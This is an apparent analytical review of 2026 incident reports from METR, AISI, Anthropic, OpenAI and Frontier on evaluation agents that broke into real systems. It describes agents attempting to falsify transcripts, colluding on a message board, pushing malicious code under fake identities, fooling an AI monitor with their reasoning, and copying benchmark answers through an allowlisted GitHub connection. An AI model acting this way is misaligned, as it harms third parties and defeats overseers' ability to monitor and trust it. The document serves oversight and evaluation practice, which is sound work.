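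METR therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were clock readings, correct to within seconds, and ten were estimates, correct to within a few minutes. This is a better check because the true times came from OpenAI's systems, but ten estimates are too few to rule out occasional large errors. If one estimate in ten were off by hours, a random sample of ten would include none of these errors about 35% of the time.

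METR's times for the main events also closely match OpenAI's published timeline. METR puts the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 the next morning, and the first agent command on such a server at around 16:00 that day. OpenAI gives 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07. METR took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines, so the two sets of times may not be fully independent.

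OpenAI puts the first write to the new message board at 16:01 on 8 July, while METR puts the first message at about 23:00. These times probably refer to different events, since METR also reports that the agent that founded the board discovered how to create entries about seven hours before it posted a message there.

Readers can rely on the order of events that were hours apart, but should be more careful about which of several agents did something first. In one case, METR found three agents that seemed to have made a discovery before the agent whose version spread. It lists inaccurate timestamps as one possible reason the earlier versions did not spread.

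### Whether the records were genuine

METR found small tests of falsification that affected about 7% of the transcripts. This is probably an underestimate, since its scan missed some cases. METR found no sign that agents had succeeded in altering a transcript after the fact.

METR acknowledges that successful falsification might leave no trace. It argues that crude tests are far from perfect concealment, and that if agents had progressed from one to the other, it would have expected to find attempts of intermediate quality. This argument is reasonable, particularly because the agents tended to announce their successes on the board, but METR did not search the board thoroughly for such announcements.

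Agents may also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. OpenAI made the copy a week after the period under investigation ended and a day after agents had again gained administrator control of the system that held the board. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. It had no transcripts from the week before the copy was made, so it could not check whether agents had changed or deleted messages during that time.

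Developers therefore need a copy of their logs that the agent cannot reach. A separate system should receive each entry as it is made, block later changes, and use credentials that are never present in the agent's environment. Investigators could then compare the transcript with the protected copy instead of searching the transcript for signs that it was falsified. OpenAI's plan of action includes stronger isolation and wider monitoring but does not mention such a protected copy.

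Such a copy would guard against the agent but not against the company that owns it. OpenAI assured METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to contradict this. A developer could support such an assurance by giving an outsider a hash of each log soon after the run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. The hashes would expose later edits, but would not show whether the developer had left out a run.

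### Relying on a model that took part in the incident

METR used AI because there was so much text to read, even though the model it mainly used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would hold roughly a billion words, and one person would need more than 30 working years to read them. METR's analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, too many for three people to check in six days.

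METR caught several mistakes, some only after a delay. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early scan for deception missed falsified entries that a more specific scan found later. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, several of which were false alarms.

METR also found problems with judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board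 had approved the change.

METR saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed one. METR worried that reading about agents colluding might encourage the model to collude too.

This bias weakens some findings more than others. If GPT-5.6 Sol tends to excuse the agents, the evidence it found of agents knowingly breaking the rules is still fairly reliable, because it found that evidence despite the bias. Findings that something was rare or absent are less reliable. For example, METR reports that agents seldom reasoned about hiding from humans, but GPT-5.6 Sol could have produced that result by overlooking evidence. OpenAI also found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers, but it studied millions of runs, so it must have relied on automated reading too.

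A model from another developer would be a useful check. It would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's tendencies or to favour models related to Sol, and human readers could look more closely where the two models disagreed. The only other model METR names in its analysis is GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family. METR does not say whether OpenAI would have allowed an outside model.

OpenAI might reasonably object to sending its models' raw reasoning to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that problem. Hugging Face analysed its attack log this way, using the open-weight model GLM-5.2, after the safety filters on commercial models had blocked its requests. It noted that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave its systems. Agreement between two models would still not be conclusive, because both can make the same mistake, especially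 with text as cryptic as these agents' reasoning.

Measuring how often the models are wrong still requires human readers. METR's staff read many messages and parts of many transcripts, but their analysis agents had usually picked out the passages. Checking what an AI has flagged reveals only its false alarms, so people also have to read randomly chosen passages, without seeing the AI's labels first, to find what it missed.

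This would work poorly for rare events, which a small random sample will probably miss, but well for common ones. METR's unchecked labels for why 100 agents joined the attack would be good ones to check, because the relevant reasoning is probably in a short stretch of each transcript. If readers agreed with 90 of the 100 labels for an agent's main motive, and those labels were typical of the model's work, the model's error rate would probably be between about 6% and 17%. METR's ranking, which puts the scorer ahead of solutions or transcripts by about two to one, would then hold unless nearly all the errors favored the scorer.

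## How far can evaluators' reports on their own failures be checked?

Outsiders can check the events in a self-report that left traces on someone else's systems, such as a public code proposal or a hacked website. They can rarely check the counts or the explanation of what went wrong, because the evaluator holds the records behind them. Unlike METR, which had to ask a company for transcripts, an evaluator investigating its own test already has them, but it also decides which ones to search, what to count and how to describe the result.

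Two cases from July 2026 show how much those decisions matter. AISI reported on a hacking test that it ran itself. Irregular's faulty test environment became known through its customers. When Anthropic, one of those customers, looked again, it found an incident it had missed and withdrew several of its first conclusions.

### AISI's account of its own test

AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for agents to break into, with one it already used. Seven models attempted the challenge in 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

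On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. OpenAI also gives roughly one hour, but it learned of the incident from AISI, so its figure doesn't independently confirm AISI's. That hour starts at the alert, but the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, so it had gone on for up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed. The alert came only because one agent used a service that security tools watch for, and AISI might have taken longer to notice an agent that didn't.

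AISI published a 35-page technical report alongside its summary post, and the two differ slightly in emphasis. In the post, AISI gives four reasons for the behaviour: the agent's persistence, a hard task that faulty prompts sometimes made harder, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and a lack of instructions about using the internet. According to Out-Law News, which is run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI named five possible factors in the technical report, including its decision to disable some safeguards. In the post, AISI calls that decision central to what followed but doesn't include it among the four reasons.

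AISI's statements about harm have become firmer over time. In a passage of the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), AISI wrote that no real-world harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge". In the post, it added that some actions had a limited real-world effect. By October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) stated without qualification that the incident had caused no real-world harm. AISI may have learned more since, for example from the people its agents contacted, but readers would need to see that evidence to accept the stronger claim.

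Outsiders hold records of part of this incident. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, and the maintainer saw the malicious code. OpenAI also reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI's post omits these instructions, which gave the agents clearer limits than the post suggests.

Nobody outside AISI can confirm that the other 112 runs were clean. According to *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by the security company NSFOCUS, AISI reviewed over 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run. AISI could test its review much as METR tested OpenAI's transcripts, by picking random events from any record GitHub kept of the agents' accounts and checking whether its reviewers had found them.

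### Why 19 actions are not 19 events

AISI says that most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The count therefore depends on how finely AISI divided that activity, and a different counting rule could give a much smaller number. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits. All 19 actions could belong to one incident under that definition. Because it includes implicit limits, the definition would also cover agents that nobody had told to leave outsiders alone.

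Runs are a better unit to count than actions. AISI traced 17 actions to Mythos 5 and two to a single run by GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten runs were affected in all, so nine must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
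| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5% to 14% |

Mythos 5 stands out on these figures. But the intervals are accurate only if the runs were independent, and AISI's were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and reused. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Some of the ten runs might have stayed within bounds if an earlier agent had left nothing behind, so the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show. To judge how often a model goes out of bounds unprompted, readers would need to know which runs began before the first message appeared and which agents read it.

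The faulty prompts cause a similar problem. In "a number of runs", AISI's prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI says some agents also misbehaved with correct instructions, but the post does not break down the runs by prompt. If 60 runs had the faulty prompt and eight of the ten affected runs were among them, the rate of affected runs would be 13% with the faulty prompt and 3% without it, and much of the blame would fall on AISI's test. If the affected runs were split evenly between the two groups, the prompt would matter much less.

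### One test environment, three customers

By Anthropic's account, it found the fault in the environment built by its supplier, Irregular, before Irregular did. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, all involving Irregular's environment. It told Irregular on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet.

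Anthropic and OpenAI both report that a fault in the environment gave their models internet access, contrary to the prompts. Both also describe a model breaking into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. They may be describing the same challenge, and even the same victim. Neither company names the site, so anyone counting the affected organisations across the three developers could count one twice.

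The companies differ more on responsibility. OpenAI, like Meta, described a misconfiguration, though it promised to review its own approach to outside testing. In July, Anthropic described both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding. A misconfiguration is a setting that departs from the agreed design, while a misunderstanding means that the two sides had different designs in mind. Anthropic also acknowledged that its own prompt contained the false statement about internet access, and that both companies could have checked the connections and read the logs more thoroughly.

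By 9 September, Anthropic was describing the immediate cause as a configuration error in a third party's environment (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). That places more of the responsibility on Irregular. It is also the more plausible explanation, because one error in a shared environment could affect three customers at once, whereas three separate misunderstandings would be a coincidence. Irregular could still have caused all three misunderstandings by describing the environment ambiguously to each customer.

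The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than as independent failures by models, which explains how the models got online but not what they did there. Mythos 5 was also responsible for the worst behaviour in AISI's test, which AISI ran in its own research environment with the internet deliberately open. The shared vendor's error can't explain similar conduct by the same model under two different evaluators.

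Several basic facts are missing from both OpenAI's account and Anthropic's July post:

- when the connection opened
- how many runs took place while it was open
- which company was supposed to test the isolation

OpenAI also does not name the models involved or say how many of their runs went online. Only Irregular could provide these details for all its customers. According to OpenAI, Irregular's promised white paper will cover best practices for containment and for running hacking tests securely. Such a paper could help other evaluators without disclosing these details.

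### The missing denominator

Anthropic's July figures invite a simple division. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which makes the behaviour look extremely rare. But Anthropic says that most of its hacking tests are not connected to the internet. An agent in a sealed sandbox can't attack a real company, whatever it would have done with a connection. The overall share is the product of three others:

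share of runs ending in a break-in = share with an open connection × share of those in which the agent goes online × share of those in which it breaks into a real system

Dividing six by 141,006 mixes two rates without measuring either: the share of runs with an open connection, which depends on the evaluator, and the share of online agents that break into something, which depends mostly on the model and its instructions.

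The number of runs with an open connection is the more informative denominator. Seven runs ended in a break-in, by Anthropic's later count, so the rate would be one in a thousand if 7,000 runs had an open connection and one in ten if 70 did. Anthropic did not give this number in July, and the summary of the September assessment omits it too. The July post also does not say how many times Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the challenge in which four of its runs attacked the same company. If it made only four attempts, all of them ended in an attack.

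Anthropic later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The number of known break-ins had gone up, but seven runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times smaller than the July ratio. The ratio fell only because Anthropic had searched more transcripts.

AISI's 8% is easier to interpret because all 122 of its runs had internet access. It is still about 1,900 times Anthropic's July ratio, but comparing the two would wrongly suggest that models behaved far worse at AISI, which also counted acts less serious than break-ins. Anthropic also built a simulated challenge that could not be solved within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably inflated because an automated auditor was actively trying to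 provoke misbehaviour. Figures for broadly similar conduct therefore range from 0.004% to 82%, depending largely on which runs are included in the total.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's wider search first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by that step. It found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity, so there may be milder cases Anthropic has not counted. Finding all four known cases is also weak evidence that the search was thorough, partly because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. With only four cases, the Wilson interval for the search's detection rate starts at 51%, so it could miss almost half of such incidents.

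In any search where Claude reads a model's reasoning, that reasoning can mislead Claude. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing AI monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### What Anthropic's second look changed

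Anthropic's two accounts of the same events, published six weeks apart, show how far a first self-report can be off.

| Point | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Damage by Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
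| Why the models attacked | They believed that real systems were part of the simulation | Their reasoning was biased towards that belief, and they were reckless |
| An internal research model's decision to stop | A possible sign that newer models behave better | Possibly luck, since the model kept attacking in most reruns |

Most of these changes count against Anthropic. The changes in interpretation are more informative than the extra incident, which is not surprising because further searching can only add to the total. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. That explanation suited Anthropic, which sells the models. Anthropic now says that it was in a hurry to disclose and should not have relied on the models' own statements about what they believed.

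Haste would normally produce overstatements as well as understatements, though, and most of these mistakes understated the incidents. One exception concerns the malicious software that Mythos 5 published, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately test new software, so the harm was probably smaller than it appeared in July.

According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in the January incident after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic and Irregular are best placed to explain whether the test harness gave the model any way to stop.

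Anthropic reached its new interpretation partly through experiments that nobody could do with transcripts alone. It showed each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also edited the transcript to make the surroundings look more real and reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the malicious software. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11% without the edits, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It abandoned that route only when the transcript included a line explicitly placing the host on the public internet. Anthropic concedes that it relied heavily on AI graders and could not check all of their output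 by hand, and that a model restarted partway through a bad run may continue it.

UK AISI's researchers ran comparable experiments on their own incident because it was still unclear what the agent had understood. Using simulated copies of the original test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often gives invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also often attacks even when it says, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers focused on Mythos 5's most severe behaviour, so their investigation provides less evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident.

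AISI looks better if the model is to blame and Anthropic looks better if the test is, yet both concluded that the model's reasoning was at fault, so their findings support each other. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two institutions still disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.

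Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. An outside investigator would have struggled to discover this, because even a full set of transcripts from the incidents would not have revealed that the other version existed.

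Inside knowledge of this kind is the best argument for letting organisations investigate themselves. They know what the settings were meant to be, and a developer can rerun its own model. The conflict of interest is most damaging in the first few weeks, when the organisation has to explain the failure before it has fully investigated it. Readers should treat an early explanation as provisional if it places the fault where it least harms the organisation. They should also check whether later coverage reflects any corrections. In its article on the September assessment, The Next Web still reported that the model had believed the information in its environment, a claim Anthropic had just withdrawn.

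### Where METR's reviews fit in

AISI had not settled the scope of its planned METR review when it announced the review in August. On 9 September, Anthropic announced a signed agreement with METR that covers all four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are free to share confidential information. These terms are much broader than the six days and seven questions METR had at OpenAI.

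The planned review proved useful before METR had reported anything. While assembling records for METR, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its July search had missed, and these led it to the January incident. Having to hand over a complete set of records gave Anthropic a reason to check for missing ones.

A separate METR document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is easy to mistake for this review. It assesses part of a general report on the risks from Anthropic's models. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of that report, under older terms that let the company veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Their review is therefore not an independent check on Anthropic's account of the incidents.

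METR runs agents in its own tests, so it faces the same risk as the organisations it reviews. In a security update on 31 August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised more detail. The update does not give the number of runs or the scan's method. Anthropic's own scan missed the transcripts of an incident from January, so in July Anthropic could honestly have said that the scan had found no incident from that month.

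METR's access at Anthropic could let it count the runs with an open connection, which is the most important missing figure. METR could also test Anthropic's search for missed incidents, but random sampling from all 9.2 million flagged transcripts would not be enough. If it read 300 of them and found no incidents, the upper end of the Wilson interval for the share missed would be 1.3%, or more than 100,000 transcripts. METR would learn far more by first reading as many runs as it could from Irregular's environment, where every known incident took place.

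## What must a report say about the sandbox and its network access?

Evaluators should disclose enough about a sandbox for readers to tell whether an agent broke through a barrier or used a connection somebody had left open. Frontier Security's report on Kimi K3 left this unclear at first, and much of the press described a breakout.

Frontier published the report on 6 August 2026. The firm had been testing how well Kimi K3 handled defensive security work, using tasks built on Inspect, AISI's open-source harness. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Frontier's post at length. The model checked which outside addresses it could reach and found GitHub among them. It then downloaded the benchmark's public repository and read the solution from its own copy. It did not attack anyone. Frontier called this specification gaming, in which a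 model achieves the measured goal without doing what the evaluator intended.

### From an escape to an allowed address

Early news reports differed on what had happened and whose sandbox it was. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described a model that broke out of a cyber-testing environment. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli yapay zeka modeli "Kimi K3", İngiltere hükümetinin test ortamından kaçmayı başardı* (2026) reported that AISI ran the environment, although AISI had only written the software. *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China’s Kimi Broke Out* (2026) said the loophole was in AISI's framework. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) attributed the breakout to a misconfiguration that left outbound internet access open.

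Frontier clarified on 8 August that the sandbox blocked most of the web but had an allowlist so that the test machines could install and update software. The list included GitHub and sites that distribute Python and Debian packages. Kimi K3 had therefore used a permitted connection that the testers did not expect it to have, and had not broken through a barrier.

Each version supports a different conclusion. If the model had broken out of Inspect, it would have shown a dangerous skill, and everyone using Inspect would need a fix. If the whole internet had been open, the agent could have reached any company's website. An allowlist that permits too much is a narrower problem, which the tester can fix by deleting a line.

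The correction did not fully replace the first version. On 11 August, *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, explained the allowlist but still said the model had broken through its sandbox. The OECD's incident monitor has a partly machine-written entry headed *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Paganini reports that Felony Bench, a website that tallies AI incidents, lists Moonshot alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into real organisations.

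Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had grouped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's and Meta's tests were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI connected its test on purpose. The Kimi K3 case most resembles the accidental connections, though its network opening was much smaller.

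### Who left GitHub open?

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told *Wired* that the firm had found a leak in the sandbox. AISI replied that the claims were "inaccurate and irresponsible" and that users are responsible for configuring Inspect. Frontier said it had not intentionally enabled internet access, according to eSecurity Planet. Moonshot declined to comment to 每日经济新闻.

Two accounts suggest that Frontier was using default settings. The technology outlet 量子位 states in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026) that the test ran in Inspect's default sandbox. Callahan's *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (2026) reports that Frontier believed its configuration was the default for this type of test, but quotes nobody to support this.

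AISI's guidance makes that explanation doubtful. According to *Sandboxing*, AISI's current guide to Inspect, a tester who supplies no configuration file gets a container with no network access. Supplying a file replaces all the automatic settings, including the network block, so the container can reach the whole internet if the file does not mention the network. AISI therefore tells users to add the block themselves unless the test needs a connection.

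Neither of these defaults produces an allowlist. If the rules were the same in August, someone must have chosen to allow access to GitHub, but it may not have been Frontier. Inspect automatically uses any configuration file it finds in a task's folder, so a firm running a ready-made benchmark can inherit network settings it did not write. A cloud provider's settings could have the same effect. In either case, Frontier could be right that it never meant to allow access, and AISI could also be right that the fault was not in Inspect. The configuration file would probably settle the matter.

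Frontier was running the test and should have checked the setting, whoever wrote it. Frontier sells evaluations of AI models, so it also had a commercial reason to describe the problem as a leak in a well-known government tool. AISI had a reputation to defend, but its account of who configures Inspect is easy to check against its public guide.

### Did Kimi K3 behave worse than other models?

Singer argued that Kimi K3 lacks the internal guardrails of other advanced models and called it "a very good hacking model". According to The Standard, Frontier also warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut. But if other models would also copy the answers, the test does not show that Kimi K3 is less restrained.

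AISI had published evidence on this question on 21 July, about two weeks before Frontier's report. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how five OpenAI and Anthropic models behaved in capture-the-flag tests. Researchers counted an action as cheating if the model took it as an unintended shortcut to the goal and it was either outside the task's scope or against its rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

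An AI monitor read each run's reasoning and actions and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases people identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

Every model AISI tested cheated in some runs. AISI examined 475 runs per model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The cheating rate for Claude Mythos Preview comes from ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026).

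| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11% to 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6% to 11% |

Chance would not easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview, but most neighbouring models are too close to rank. If the 475 runs include repeated attempts at the same tasks, the uncertainty is greater. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and thinks training methods matter more.

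Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, which is close to what Kimi K3 did. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, searched its old transcripts and also found models looking up walkthroughs and answers to capture-the-flag challenges. Kimi K3's conduct therefore looks fairly ordinary. To show that it was worse, Frontier would have had to run other models on the same tasks in the same sandbox and compare how often each one did what Kimi K3 did.

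The claim about hacking ability has even less support, because downloading a public repository takes no hacking skill. In a joint British and American assessment (NIST, 2026), Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest publicly released models succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3 can therefore attack weakly defended systems on its own, but much less reliably than its best competitors.

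### How an open connection changes a score

Even when nobody outside the test comes to harm, an open connection can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model can solve a share *h* of the tasks by itself, and finds a published answer for a share *c* of the rest. If the scorer checks only the flag, the model's score is:

score = h + (1 − h) × c

A model that can solve 40% of the tasks itself and finds answers online to a quarter of the others would score 55%. The extra 15 points depend on which sites the allowlist permits and whether the answers are public. On a benchmark whose solutions are not online, the same network access might add nothing.

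Closing the network can make a score too low, because an agent that cannot download an ordinary tool may fail a task it could otherwise have solved. Two evaluators who allow different network access can therefore report different scores for the same model, even if both calculated them correctly.

Reading the transcripts corrects only part of this. If 55 of 100 runs succeeded but 15 of those used a copied answer, an evaluator could count the 15 as failures and report 40% instead of 55%. But the agent might have solved some of those tasks without copying if it had not found the answers. The fairest correction is to repeat those tasks with the answers out of reach. If that is impossible, the evaluator should publish both figures.

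AISI's rates suggest that GPT-5.4's score would have risen by only about 14 points even if every detected cheating attempt had succeeded on a task the model could not otherwise solve. Attempts that the monitor missed could add more. AISI says that staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and that it knows of no undetected cheating in those results, but this does not rule out cheating that its checks missed. It also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

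To know whether an agent went online, an evaluator needs records of its commands and connections. Asking the model is a poor substitute. In AISI's study, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it, and they often did not mention it in their chain of thought.

### The facts a report should include

Readers need nine facts about the sandbox and the test conditions. Each helps them judge both whether the setup was safe and whether the finding follows from the evidence.

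| Fact | For judging the safety of the setup | For judging the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Type of isolation | Which barriers separated the agent from outside systems | Which barrier, if any, the agent got past |
| Intended and actual egress policy | Which outsiders the agent could affect | Whether it used a permitted connection |
| Name resolution and package mirrors | What stayed open for routine maintenance | Whether it could fetch answers or send out data |
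| Tests from inside before the runs | What grounds the evaluator had for trusting the sandbox | Whether the stated policy matched the agent's real limits |
| Credentials within reach | What the agent could do on systems it reached | Whether gaining access took skill |
| Instructions about the internet and scope | Whether the agent had clear limits | Whether it disobeyed, misunderstood or had no rule to break |
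| Safeguards switched off | Which protections were missing | Whether the public product might behave the same way |
| Whether the task was solvable as intended | How strongly the test encouraged workarounds | Whether similar behaviour is likely on ordinary tasks |
| Monitoring and stop conditions | How long a problem could continue | How likely it is that other incidents went unnoticed |

"Sandboxed" can describe several kinds of protection. The protocol that accompanies AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* separates three: limits on the model's tools, barriers that protect the host machine, and controls on network traffic. AISI offers virtual machines for high-risk tests because they isolate the agent more strongly than ordinary containers. If a report doesn't specify which protections were used, readers may mistake an open network address for a failure of the container, as many did with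 Kimi K3. They may also assume that the model is offline because its container has no network access, but AISI warns that blocking the container's network does not affect tools that run outside it, such as web search.

A report must state both the egress policy the evaluator intended and how it actually worked. Readers who see only the intended policy will believe that the agent was cut off when it was not, and they need both to tell an accident from a deliberate choice such as AISI's decision to open the internet. The easiest way to disclose the settings is to publish the configuration file. In Harbor, another evaluation framework, a task's configuration file can set network access to full, none or a list of permitted hosts, as Harbor's *Network Policy* explains. Publishing a one-line setting like this would have settled much of the argument about Kimi K3.

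A report should name the sandbox platform and its version along with the configuration file, because different software can interpret the same file differently. Under Docker, the container system that Inspect supports by default, a custom file that does not mention the network gives the agent internet access. On METR's test platform, Hawk, the same omission normally leaves the agent without access, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*. Hawk also has a strict setting under which the evaluator's list of hosts overrides any network access requested in the benchmark's own file. This guards against inherited settings, which are one possible explanation for Frontier's problem.

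Name resolution is the lookup that turns a web address into the number a computer connects to. Frontier's account mentions that the lookup for GitHub worked, but a successful lookup does not prove that the agent can connect to the site. In some of Hawk's modes, the agent receives only placeholder numbers, and a separate system allows or blocks the connection.

A report should cover access to package mirrors, the servers from which machines install software, even if that access is meant only for maintenance. OpenAI's agents used a package store to exchange messages, and Kimi K3 reached the answers through Frontier's maintenance list. METR notes that an allowlist generally cannot stop an agent from sending data to a permitted site, for example by uploading it to a package index. Some of Hawk's stricter modes let agents download from GitHub but not upload to it. That would protect other people's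 projects but would not have protected Frontier's score, because Kimi K3 only needed to download. METR can also limit access to particular repositories, so an evaluator could allow necessary software while blocking the answer key.

Evaluators should check a sandbox from the agent's position before the first run and report what they tried. Frontier's sandbox blocked most websites, so a tester who tried a few at random would probably have seen every attempt fail and concluded that the agent was offline. The check should include each kind of site on the allowlist and the places where the benchmark's answers are published. AISI has examined what agents can learn about their surroundings from inside a sandbox, partly because an agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently. If a report omits these checks, readers may mistake the evaluator's belief that the sandbox was sealed for evidence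 that it was.

A report should say which passwords or access keys the agent could reach, because they affect both how much harm it could do and how readers should interpret its actions. With a key to a GitHub account, an agent could change the projects that account controls as well as read public code. If the report doesn't mention the key, readers may think the agent broke in when it used a key somebody had left there. Hawk keeps the keys for calling the model outside the sandbox.

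The wording of the prompt matters most for claims about guardrails. AISI's definition of cheating depends on the task's scope and rules, so readers can't apply it without knowing them. If Frontier told Kimi K3 not to look for solutions online, the model broke a rule. If the prompt asked only for the right answer, the model took an obvious shortcut, and it is much less convincing to call that a missing guardrail. Readers also need to know about any false statements in the prompt, such as Anthropic's assurance that its models had no internet access.

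Evaluators should list the safeguards they switched off and say whether these were part of the model or of the service around it. Cyber classifiers are usually part of the service, so people who download an open-weight model do not get them unless they add their own. Comparing such a model with a filtered commercial product is therefore weak evidence of which model is more restrained. The comparison may still be relevant to what criminals can use, which is the stronger part of Frontier's argument. If a report on a closed model does not mention that filters were disabled, readers could expect the public product to behave the same way. An OpenAI spokesperson made this objection about AISI's tests, telling Scientific American that their conditions "do not reflect ordinary use".

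An impossible task can make a model seem more inclined to misbehave than it usually is. One test in AISI's cheating study was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. The attempt failed and did no damage, but it shows what the model was willing to do, though not how often it would do so on a solvable task. Evaluators should confirm that a task can be solved under the same network rules the agent will face, because a solution that worked with internet access may fail without it.

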